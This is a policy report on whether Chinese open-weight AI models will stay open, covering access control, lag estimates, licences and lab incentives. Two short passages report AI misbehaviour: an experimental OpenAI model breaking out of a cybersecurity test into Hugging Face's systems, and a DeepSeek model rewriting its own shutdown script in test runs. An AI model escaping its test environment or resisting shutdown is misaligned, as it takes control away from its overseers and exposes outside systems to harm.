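# Will Chinese AI Models Stay Open, and How Much Leverage Does America's Lead in Frontier Access Give It?

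## Open weights, hosted access and the size of the American lead

A trained large language model is a file of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one and repeats the process. Training is the expensive part, and it sets the weights. Running the model does not change them, so a copy of the file works as well as the original.

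In December 2026, the strongest models belong to American companies that keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. The strongest models with published weights, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The United States can therefore withhold access, as it did in June 2026 when Washington cut foreign users off from two models made by the American company Anthropic. Everyone else can fall back on the Chinese models for as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them. The value of the American lead depends partly on its size, and measurements of that size disagree more than the headlines suggest.

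### What a download gives, and what it leaves out

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of who uses such models, applies the term to any weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, regardless of the licence or how much the developer has disclosed. Many people say "open source" instead. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) calls this an imprecise shorthand, because developers don't usually publish the training data or the code.

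Source code is the human-readable text of a program, and anyone who has it can see how the program works, change it and rebuild it. Weights are closer to the finished program. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and change its behaviour by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning), but cannot rebuild it from scratch. A few developers release more than weights. Nvidia publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released some of the training environments for its MiMo V2.6 Pro (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*).

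Open models can still come with conditions. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash carries the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Such a licence restrains people who fear a lawsuit, but it can't technically prevent anyone who has the weights from running the model.

Hardware is the tighter limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the newsletter Interconnects. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which must all fit in the memory of linked AI chips. Many large models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each fragment of text (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion and uses 16 billion at a time), but the machine still has to store the rest. The equipment for running the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars,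 according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). By contrast, Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model has 600 million weights and fits on a phone. Many people can download a leading open model, but far fewer have the hardware to run one. The rest can rent access from a cloud company, such as Fireworks or Together, that has loaded the weights onto its own machines.

### Who controls what

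The alternative to downloading a model is hosted access, in which the customer uses it on someone else's servers through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets the customer's software send requests. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that never publishes the weights can watch for misuse, repair safeguards, choose its users and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently gives up these controls, while users gain privacy, the freedom to adapt the model, and a copy to build on that no supplier can change or retire.

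| | Closed model on its developer's servers | Open weights on a cloud host's servers | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end access | The developer, or its government by order | The host, or the host's government; the user can move to another host | Nobody at a distance |
| Who can change or retire the model | The developer | The host, within its own service | The user |
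| Who can see the requests | The developer | The host | The user |
| Who sets the safeguards | The developer, who can revise them at any time | The host can add filters | The user, who can also strip them out |
| What the developer's government can still do | Stop the service, or decide who gets it | Stop the next release | Stop the next release |

A single model can move from hosted access to open weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. Between those dates, the company could have cut off all users' access.

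The middle column matters because a foreign ministry that rents a Chinese model from an American cloud company still depends on the United States. But it depends much less than a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI does, because a host in another country can offer the same model.

A provider's control can also restrict users without a government order. In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

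### The field in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December 2026, on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini models are also closed. Meta's Llama was the leading open-weight family through much of 2024, but Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, is closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, lists it as available by API only.

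Five Chinese model families now dominate discussion of open weights: Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, GLM from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and the models of DeepSeek and MiniMax. The top place among them changes every few months. Shen (2026) reported in July that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. Kimi K3 overshadowed it within weeks. By 20 October, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, from outside these five families, was the top open model in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Kimi K3.1 Pro has led the firm's long-run index since November.

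Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API, while American open-weight models include Amazon's Ergo (released on 1 December), Beam from the start-up Reflection, Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's older GPT-OSS. "The gap" can therefore mean the difference between open and closed models or between Chinese and American ones, and writers slip from one meaning to the other.

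### How many months

Raschka measured the lag using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the Kimi weights on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then Fable 5.2 had raised the frontier to 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, scores 323 and was 177 days behind.

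Both Kimi figures are right. The lag at release shows how quickly an open lab caught up with a particular closed model, while the lag today shows how outdated a capability users of open weights have to accept. Today's lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model, then drops. Neither figure predicts how long the open labs will need to reach 368. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap between labs is longer.

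Epoch AI, using its own composite index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. The eight-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch likens it to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch also estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. The likeliest explanation is that the frontier moves in jumps, so an open model can match a closed one released only four months earlier and still be well behind the newest models. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in Epoch's table, has a central estimate of about 152, with an interval from 148 to 159, which is wider than the eight-point gap.

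Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The data end around December 2025, before the releases that changed many people's views.

Analysts disagree about how much those releases changed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted Kimi K3 with the estimates of a six-to-12-month lead that had comforted American policymakers. Interconnects judged that K3 had cut the lead from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and thought it less impressive in practice than on benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed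 models by 4 months*, mention that Epoch's four-month estimate was slightly more than the three months it had found in October 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, offer the account that best fits these findings. They argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed lab finds a new way to make models more capable and narrowing as others work out the method. They measured three such eras and found that open models took half as long to catch up in each as in the one before. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, but the cycle would explain why estimates from different months conflict even if each was measured correctly.

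### Kimi K3, ahead and far behind

In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) but trailed far behind some American models in advanced mathematics. It scored 1,679 on a coding ranking in which people choose between two models' results, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, The Decoder reported. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it got about 39 percent, while some American models got close to 90 percent.

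Government testers found a similar shortfall in hacking. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran two tests on K3 before its weights came out and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model must turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at such work, which scored 24 percent. The most serious attacks let an attacker run any code they choose on the target, and K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

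In the second test, "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The two most capable closed models completed them six and seven times.

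The assessment is preliminary and narrow. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their evaluations, and K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see their full ability, so they compared K3 with something stronger than an ordinary customer could use. The simulated network also had no defenders and included a deliberate way in. Still, the difference between 17 and 28.5, and especially the difference between 0 and 20, are hard to attribute to noise.

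Earlier in July, before it could test K3, AISI tried to measure in months how far open models trailed closed ones in cyber work. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models four months older. On The Last Ones, a longer test on a network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it fell below a closed model that was seven months older and had not led the field in cyber work. Both models lagged further on the longer test. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to keep to a plan. It put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and said the estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the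 sharp jump that closed models made in April 2026.

Percentages are a worse measure of the gap because their meaning depends on the scale. Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models at 3 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) used about the same figure for the gap between China and America. K3's lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding is also about 3 percent of the score. If the usual formula for such ratings applies, people preferred K3's work in about 57 of 100 comparisons. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8 percent below Fable 5.2. K3 solved fewer than half as many of FrontierMath's hardest problems as the leaders did.

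For a customer who doesn't need a model for the hardest work, price may outweigh all this. AISI estimated that one full run at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Counting the users

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so a test script that fetches the same small model every night adds one each time, while a bank that copies the weights once and serves 10,000 employees adds only one. The count excludes other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

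Company figures need more care. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. The Google and Meta figures come from Hugging Face alone, where Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads in 2026, still nearly five times Google's count.

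Models with fewer than ten billion weights, well short of the frontier, make up about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own mid-year figures, reports that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25. When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of their size, the American models GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell below the norm.

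Derivatives, which are models adapted from someone else's, are a better sign of commitment, because a team that has built on Qwen would have to redo work to switch. Chinese models were the base for 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. By summer, Hugging Face had counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. Lambert and Brand's count relies on a label that names the parent model, and no public count can include models that companies build and keep in house.

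Routing services come closest to measuring use. OpenRouter sells many companies' models through one interface and records how much text each one handles. The Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026, though the data cover only each month's ten most-used open models. In August 2026, by a Mozilla count that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models of any kind on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. But OpenRouter's data leave out the many developers who buy directly from a lab or a cloud host. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks alone handles more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of all AI use and 4 percent of the revenue.

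### Three questions

Based on the December figures, a country that lost access to the American services could fall back on a Chinese model that is about three months behind on a composite index and probably much further behind in advanced mathematics or long cyber operations. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing model weights by then, the best new open model would be American and about six months behind.

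It is unclear whether the Chinese releases will last. In August 2026, Webster thought that Beijing certainly had the power to stop them but had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. It is also unclear whether a lead of this size lets the United States change what other governments do, given that American companies sell access through services that they or Washington can switch off. A third question is what a country that trails, whether China or a state with no frontier developer, can do about its position before the first two are settled.

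## What can be withdrawn after a release and what cannot

"Chinese AI will stay open" can mean that people will keep the models they already have, or that Chinese companies will go on publishing new ones. Future releases depend largely on politics. Webster recounts that Xi Jinping urged openness in AI in a July 2026 speech and then, as the next of four points, urged security and controllability, which leaves Beijing free to allow the next model's release or block it. Whether weights that people have already downloaded stay usable depends instead on licence terms, spare copies and hardware.

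### What the licences permit

DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The licence's only condition is that users keep the copyright notice, and it has no clause on revocation. Under Apache 2.0, another common permissive licence, each contributor grants a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", according to the standard text reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*. The accompanying patent licence ends only if the user sues anyone on the ground that the work infringes a patent.

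The gap in the MIT text leaves it arguable whether the licence can be revoked, because whoever grants a licence can generally take it back at will. Mitchell (2023), in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, explains why lawyers doubt that this rule helps a developer who wants to withdraw a licence. Open licences nearly always come about through contracts, and a party can't cancel a contract just because it has changed its mind. Mitchell, a lawyer, reports that colleagues consider it hard or even practically impossible to revoke an MIT grant. But Mitchell also wonders whether revocation is becoming more practical now that people get so much software from a few central sites, and whether a large company might fund a revocation claim just to delay a competitor.

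Changing the licence later affects existing copies even less. If DeepSeek put its next model under stricter terms, V4.1 Flash would still carry the MIT licence. A developer can also offer an old release under new terms, but users are free to ignore them and keep the old ones. The lawyer McCoy Smith (2025), in *License Review Submission*, made a similar point about a proposed irrevocable version of the MIT licence, writing that a developer cannot revoke earlier terms for people who received the software under them. People who get a copy after the change may never learn of it. Mitchell (2022), in *Switching Open Software Terms*, notes that old copies can circulate for years with their MIT notices intact.

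These are lawyers' opinions about software, mostly with American law in mind, and a Chinese court might disagree. Such a ruling would matter to a ministry in Jakarta or Warsaw only if the developer could enforce it there.

### After a deletion

In April 2024, Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face under an Apache licence, then promptly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that people had already downloaded and reshared the model, and that Microsoft could not retract the licence. They regard this as a defect and propose licences that would let a developer acting in good faith withdraw permission altogether, add restrictions or force users to update. Their example gives users 30 days to comply. They concede that a change to the licence files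 would be unlikely to reach every downstream copy. A Chinese lab that adopted such a licence could withdraw permission from law-abiding users of its later models, but not from users of the models it has already published.

Once the official copy of a model is deleted, new users have to find a mirror and may struggle to tell whether someone has tampered with it. A cautious cloud company may drop the model, and a model with only a few dozen downloads could disappear. But a user who saved a popular model and its checksum (a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters it) has lost nothing. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive, so even a country that can't afford to run the model can store it.

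DeepSeek posted a policy on the risks of its models on the evening of 3 December, and by the next day the file was gone from its website. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) still described the policy's contents, using copies that social media users had saved.

### Renting an open model

Many users of open Chinese models rent them from a host and have no copy of their own. In June 2026 Lindy, a 25-person start-up in San Francisco, changed its default model from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4, and says that its running costs fell by about 95 percent. It rents the model from a host, Atlas Cloud, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has also made Chinese models the default for its engineers, but runs them on its own servers. If every host dropped Chinese models, Coinbase could keep using them, but Lindy would immediately need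 another model.

Spending data from the company Ramp suggest that renting is growing. The share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms serving open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January 2026 to 6.1 percent in July (Fortune, 2026). Other customers rent directly from the developer. DeepSeek's annualised revenue reached $1 billion at the end of September, and most of it presumably comes from people using DeepSeek's servers, since a company that runs the MIT-licensed weights itself owes DeepSeek nothing.

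Hosted access can end abruptly, and for more users than a government order covers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the American directive of 12 June required a licence only for foreign users of two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

A customer renting an open model can switch to another host, which Anthropic's customers could not do. A single firm may only need to change an address in its software and check that the answers haven't got worse. Moving everyone at once would be harder. DeepSeek said on 5 November that Harness, its product for running AI agents, was using about 92 trillion tokens a day, roughly twice what Fireworks handles for all its customers. Many Harness users are presumably in China and would keep their access, but if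 DeepSeek stopped serving foreigners, other hosts might not have room for those users for weeks or months.

### What a download still depends on

Model weights don't wear out, but a country has to replace the chips that run them as they do, and buy more to add capacity. According to 凤凰网科技, Chinese chips are weaker in absolute performance but already adequate for running finished models, and Nvidia still benefits most from running models, whichever country they come from. A government that downloads a Chinese model can therefore still depend on an American supplier for chips.

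Running the model also requires inference software, which loads the weights and divides the calculation among the chips. Much of this software is open source, so old versions keep working, but someone has to adapt it whenever the hardware changes.

Users of an open model are not owed repairs. Apache 2.0 supplies the work "AS IS", and Gagnon and colleagues note that open-source developers who fix bugs do so without any legal obligation. This is a bigger problem for a model than for an ordinary program, because the provider's filters run on its own servers and don't come with the download, so users have to build their own. According to ChinaTechNews, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of test runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them.

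Successor models are the hardest thing to replace. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects that started wholly or partly from the French company Mistral's models, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM, and warns that many such projects will need a new base if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed. The European think-tank CFG argues that uncritical adoption of Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, says that dependency is on the rest of the technology around the weights, which China sells while giving the models away. Both have a point, but these dependencies take longer to cause harm than dependence on a hosted service. A country that loses its supplier of new models has months or years to respond.

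### The Redis fork

Users of ordinary software have carried on by themselves from the last open release. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a program that keeps data in a computer's memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly, replaced its permissive BSD licence with a more restrictive one. Within days, the Linux Foundation (2024) announced that former Redis contributors would continue from version 7.2.4 under the old licence and a new name, Valkey. Programmers call this a fork. Amazon, Google and Oracle backed it, and the contributors who moved to it included Madelyn Olson, who had worked on Redis for six years.

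About a year later, Valkey had more than 700 contributors and Redis returned to an open licence, The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* reports. In a blog post quoted by Analytics India Magazine, Redis said its earlier licence change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own version, but had hurt relations with the community. Redis did not present its return to an open licence as a retreat forced by the fork.

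This precedent applies legally to AI, since anyone may build on the last MIT or Apache release of a model whose developer has turned closed, but it is harder to follow in practice. Valkey's programmers had the source code and years of experience with it, and could improve it one piece at a time. People who have only a model's weights can train it further, as the American company Cursor did when it built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but a true successor to Kimi would take another training run that very few organisations can afford. A fork of an open model is likely to do well in the area its new owners care about and fall behind elsewhere.

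### Twelve months without new weights

Suppose a country runs an open model that is six months behind the frontier, and all new releases stop. A year later its model is 18 months behind, less whatever the country has gained by further training:

months behind = starting lag + months since the last release − months recovered by training

A lag in months measures only how long ago the best models could do the same things, so this sum leaves out the pace of progress. That pace determines how large a gap in capability those months represent. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. At a steady rate, the country would start seven points behind and end 21 points behind. The final gap would be more than two and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

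| Assumption changed | Months behind after a year | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 21 |
| The country starts three months behind | 15 | 17.5 |
| The country starts nine months behind | 21 | 24.5 |
| Its own training achieves a quarter of the frontier's yearly progress | 15 | 17.5 |
| The frontier moves twice as fast after the releases stop | 18 | 35 |
| American companies keep publishing weights six months behind | About 6 | About 7 |

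The three-month figure is roughly Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in December 2026, and the nine-month figure is the upper end of an outside estimate for Chinese models that 凤凰网科技 cites. The quarter in the fourth row is a guess. Cursor's work suggests that further training can make an open model better at one job, but nobody has shown how many months of general progress a middle-sized country could recover this way, and it might be close to none.

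The last row matters most. Its 18-month figure holds only if every serious open developer stops, not just the Chinese ones. If Amazon kept up its December standard, a country could switch to the American model and be about six months behind at each new release. It would then rely on American companies for later models, but not for the weights it had already downloaded.

How much an 18-month lag hurts depends on whether the user has competitors. In December 2026, it would mean working with the best models of June 2025, before GPT-5 came out. A model that can summarise a planning application today will do it just as well next year, because the task does not get harder. The same goes for translation, sorting letters and searching an archive, provided the user supplies current documents to cover what happened after the model was trained. Coinbase moved routine code review and document summaries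 from American frontier models to GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 and nearly halved its AI spending. Lindy reports that its success rate held steady after it switched. Both companies chose models a few months behind, so their experience suggests that a lag of that size is tolerable, and that a longer one could plausibly be tolerable only for the same kind of work.

For some users, an unchanged model becomes less useful whenever a better one comes out, because they compete with people who can use the better one. Cyber defenders may face attackers who have the newest model. Researchers can lose a patent to whoever makes the discovery first, and businesses can fall behind competitors that hand more of their work to better agents.

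Customers do abandon ageing models when better ones are available, though an old version can stay popular for a while. The April version of DeepSeek V4 Flash was still the third most-used model on OpenRouter in August 2026, after its July successor had taken first place, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Aigazine, summarising figures from the investor Menlo Ventures, reports that open models' share of the business market fell from 19 to 11 percent in 2025, when Meta's Llama, the leading open family, had no major update after April. By Menlo's 2026 survey, Llama had fallen to 7 percent of American companies' spending on open models, while Chinese models had 89 percent. Nobody had withdrawn Llama, but better open models had appeared. In a general halt to new releases, customers would have no better open models to move to.

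### Releases that are only partly open

Kimi K3's weights are public, but its licence is not permissive. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over 12 consecutive months. The clause is meant to protect revenue, but it also lets Moonshot shut out the large cloud hosts. These companies are the most likely to obey because they have assets to lose in a lawsuit. If they were shut out, their customers would lose access too. A ministry running K3 on its own machines for its own staff would be unaffected.

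A lab can also delay releasing a model's weights. Anyone who built on K3 in the 11 days before its weights were due was relying on a promise to release them. That wait was short enough to be harmless, but a lab that held back every model's weights for six months could still call itself open while adding six months to its users' lag. In the example above, that delay would put the country a year behind instead of six months, even if no release were cancelled.

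A lab can also publish a weaker model and host the stronger one. Alibaba already does this with parts of the Qwen family, and DeepSeek's December policy would require separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Downloads of the smaller models could keep growing while the best public weights fell further behind the best Chinese hosted model. A business that builds on the hosted Qwen3-Max depends on Alibaba much as a Claude customer depends on Anthropic, and a downloaded copy of a smaller Qwen model would give it only a fallback.

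## Why Chinese companies publish their weights, and when they would stop

A company that publishes its weights under a permissive licence lets others sell its model without sharing the revenue. Chinese labs still publish theirs mainly for commercial reasons, although the state also encourages it. Some of those reasons will weaken as the companies grow, and they seem to have weakened already at Alibaba.

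### Users who would not otherwise come

Moonshot kept the weights of its first Kimi model private. According to Interconnected, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, the response was so poor that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. American programmers gradually found those models effective and cheap, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 made the front page of The New York Times. The later models were also much better than the first, so it is unclear how well a closed successor would have done.

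Sacra's *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights* describes a more defensive motive. By July 2025, DeepSeek and other open models had changed what customers expected on price and transparency, and business customers in China wanted models they could run privately. Moonshot released Kimi K2's weights to stay relevant. If that is right, labs publish their weights partly because their rivals do, and each would feel less pressure to publish if the others stopped.

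A new company that publishes its weights to get noticed needs to do so only once. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026, people tested and ranked it immediately, before anyone could download its weights.

Distrust of Chinese servers should last longer as a reason to publish weights. Interconnected notes that some customers won't send sensitive data outside their own systems, let alone to a Chinese company. A German bank can run K3 on its own machines and keep its data there. A lab's fame doesn't remove that worry, and a serious quarrel between governments would make it worse. A lab could instead sell private copies under contract, but it would have to negotiate with each customer, and many small customers would never ask.

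### Other people's chips

American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Webster argues that this makes it hard for a lab to serve users while training its next model. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups during the rush after K3's launch. Every host that loads the model onto its own chips can serve customers Moonshot would otherwise turn away.

Until K3, those hosts owed Moonshot no share of their revenue. The K3 licence requires hosts above a $20 million threshold to reach an agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to take a share of their revenue.

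A lab that is short of chips needs other companies to host its models, but it doesn't need to give the weights to everyone. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds without publishing its weights. A Chinese lab could try the same with a few chosen hosts, although American companies might hesitate to sign with it, and customers could no longer run the model themselves.

The chip shortage may also ease. DeepSeek doubled its target midway through its second funding round, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A lab with plenty of chips needs customers for its own servers, and other companies hosting its model compete for them. Looser American chip controls could therefore weaken one reason Chinese labs publish their weights. They would also help those labs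 train better models, so a country that relies on Chinese weights might get stronger releases or fewer of them.

### Reputation and price

Webster also thinks that the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 taught other Chinese start-ups how much an open release can help them attract investors and staff. Investors have come, and Moonshot's latest round valued it at about $50 billion, according to *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic raise far more with closed models. Investors and researchers want to back or join a lab that makes good models, and publishing the weights is a quick way for an unknown lab to prove that it does, but a famous lab has less need to prove it.

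Open weights also push prices down. Only the developer and its partners can sell access to a closed model, so they can charge well above what it costs to run. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to a model released under the MIT licence, so competition between hosts brings its price close to the running cost. This hurts American companies that depend on high prices, but it also limits what the Chinese developer can charge.

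A company can undercut its rivals without publishing its weights, as Alibaba did in November 2026. Its closed Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Moonshot's open K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A job with a million tokens each of input and output would cost $6 on Alibaba's model and $12 on Moonshot's. Moonshot now charges as much as an American company for one of its best models, so low prices explain less of its openness than they did a year earlier.

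### The paying customers who are meant to follow

The last part of the argument is that free models bring paid business later. Webster suggests that people who use Qwen might buy more from Chinese cloud companies. Others may try an open model and then pay its developer to host it. But Mozilla estimates that open models so far account for a third of AI use and only 4 percent of revenue. That gap gives an idea of how much revenue a lab forgoes, though part of it exists because open models are cheaper.

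Alibaba has the most to gain from keeping its best models closed because it also runs China's leading cloud business. If it publishes the weights of its flagship model, rival clouds can sell access to that model too. Shopifreaks' *Alibaba launches two closed-source AI models* (2026) attributes Alibaba's closed releases that spring to competition in the cloud market from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Alibaba can sell access to its flagship on its own servers and use smaller open models to attract developers. Moonshot doesn't have enough servers to sell access on the same scale.

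### Two years of releases

The six companies have gone different ways since January 2025.

| Company | Its strongest models | Licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open, from R1 in January 2025 to V4 in 2026 | Mainly MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed; Qwen3.8-Max announced as open; Qwen4-Max closed | Permissive for many of the smaller Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Open; K3 came out 11 days after its hosted launch and K3.1 Pro 12 days after | K2 and K2.5: large commercial users must display the model's name. K3: larger hosts need an agreement |
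| Z.ai | Open, including GLM-5.2 | Permissive (MIT or Apache 2.0) up to spring 2026 |
| MiniMax | Open, including M2.7 and M3 | M2.7: commercial use needs written permission. M3: looser |
| ByteDance | Main Doubao models sold as a service | Apache 2.0 for a smaller model, Seed-OSS, in 2025 |

In April 2026 there was good reason to expect Chinese companies to stop releasing open models. Alibaba had just released three closed models in three days, which Jordamøn (2026) saw as part of a pattern that was replacing the company's tradition of open releases. In *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, the Chinese blogger Old Zhang's AI Learning pointed to two more signs, MiniMax's new restrictions and the labelling clause in the Kimi K2.5 licence. Until then, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models had mostly come with licences that let businesses use them as they liked.

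In August, Alibaba seemed to change course. It launched Qwen3.8-Max, then its strongest model, and said that the weights would follow a week later, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). It published the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash later that month, Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) reported. Then on 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Several earlier Qwen flagships were also closed, though Stan presents this as a departure from them. On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model, covered in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). That model has 35 billion weights, about a seventieth of the 2.4 trillion in Qwen4-Max, the best version.

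Moonshot still publishes its best models but has tightened the terms. Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, was the MIT licence with one added condition, which Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users, or earned more than $20 million a month, had to display the name "Kimi K2" in the product. Under the K3 licence, the revenue threshold for companies that host the model is a twelfth as high, and those that exceed it have to sign a contract instead of just displaying a name.

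Moonshot also sells each new model for a while before anyone else can. It released the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after the hosted launch, about the same delay as for K3, and kept to its announced date both times. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covered the K3.1 Pro release on 5 November.

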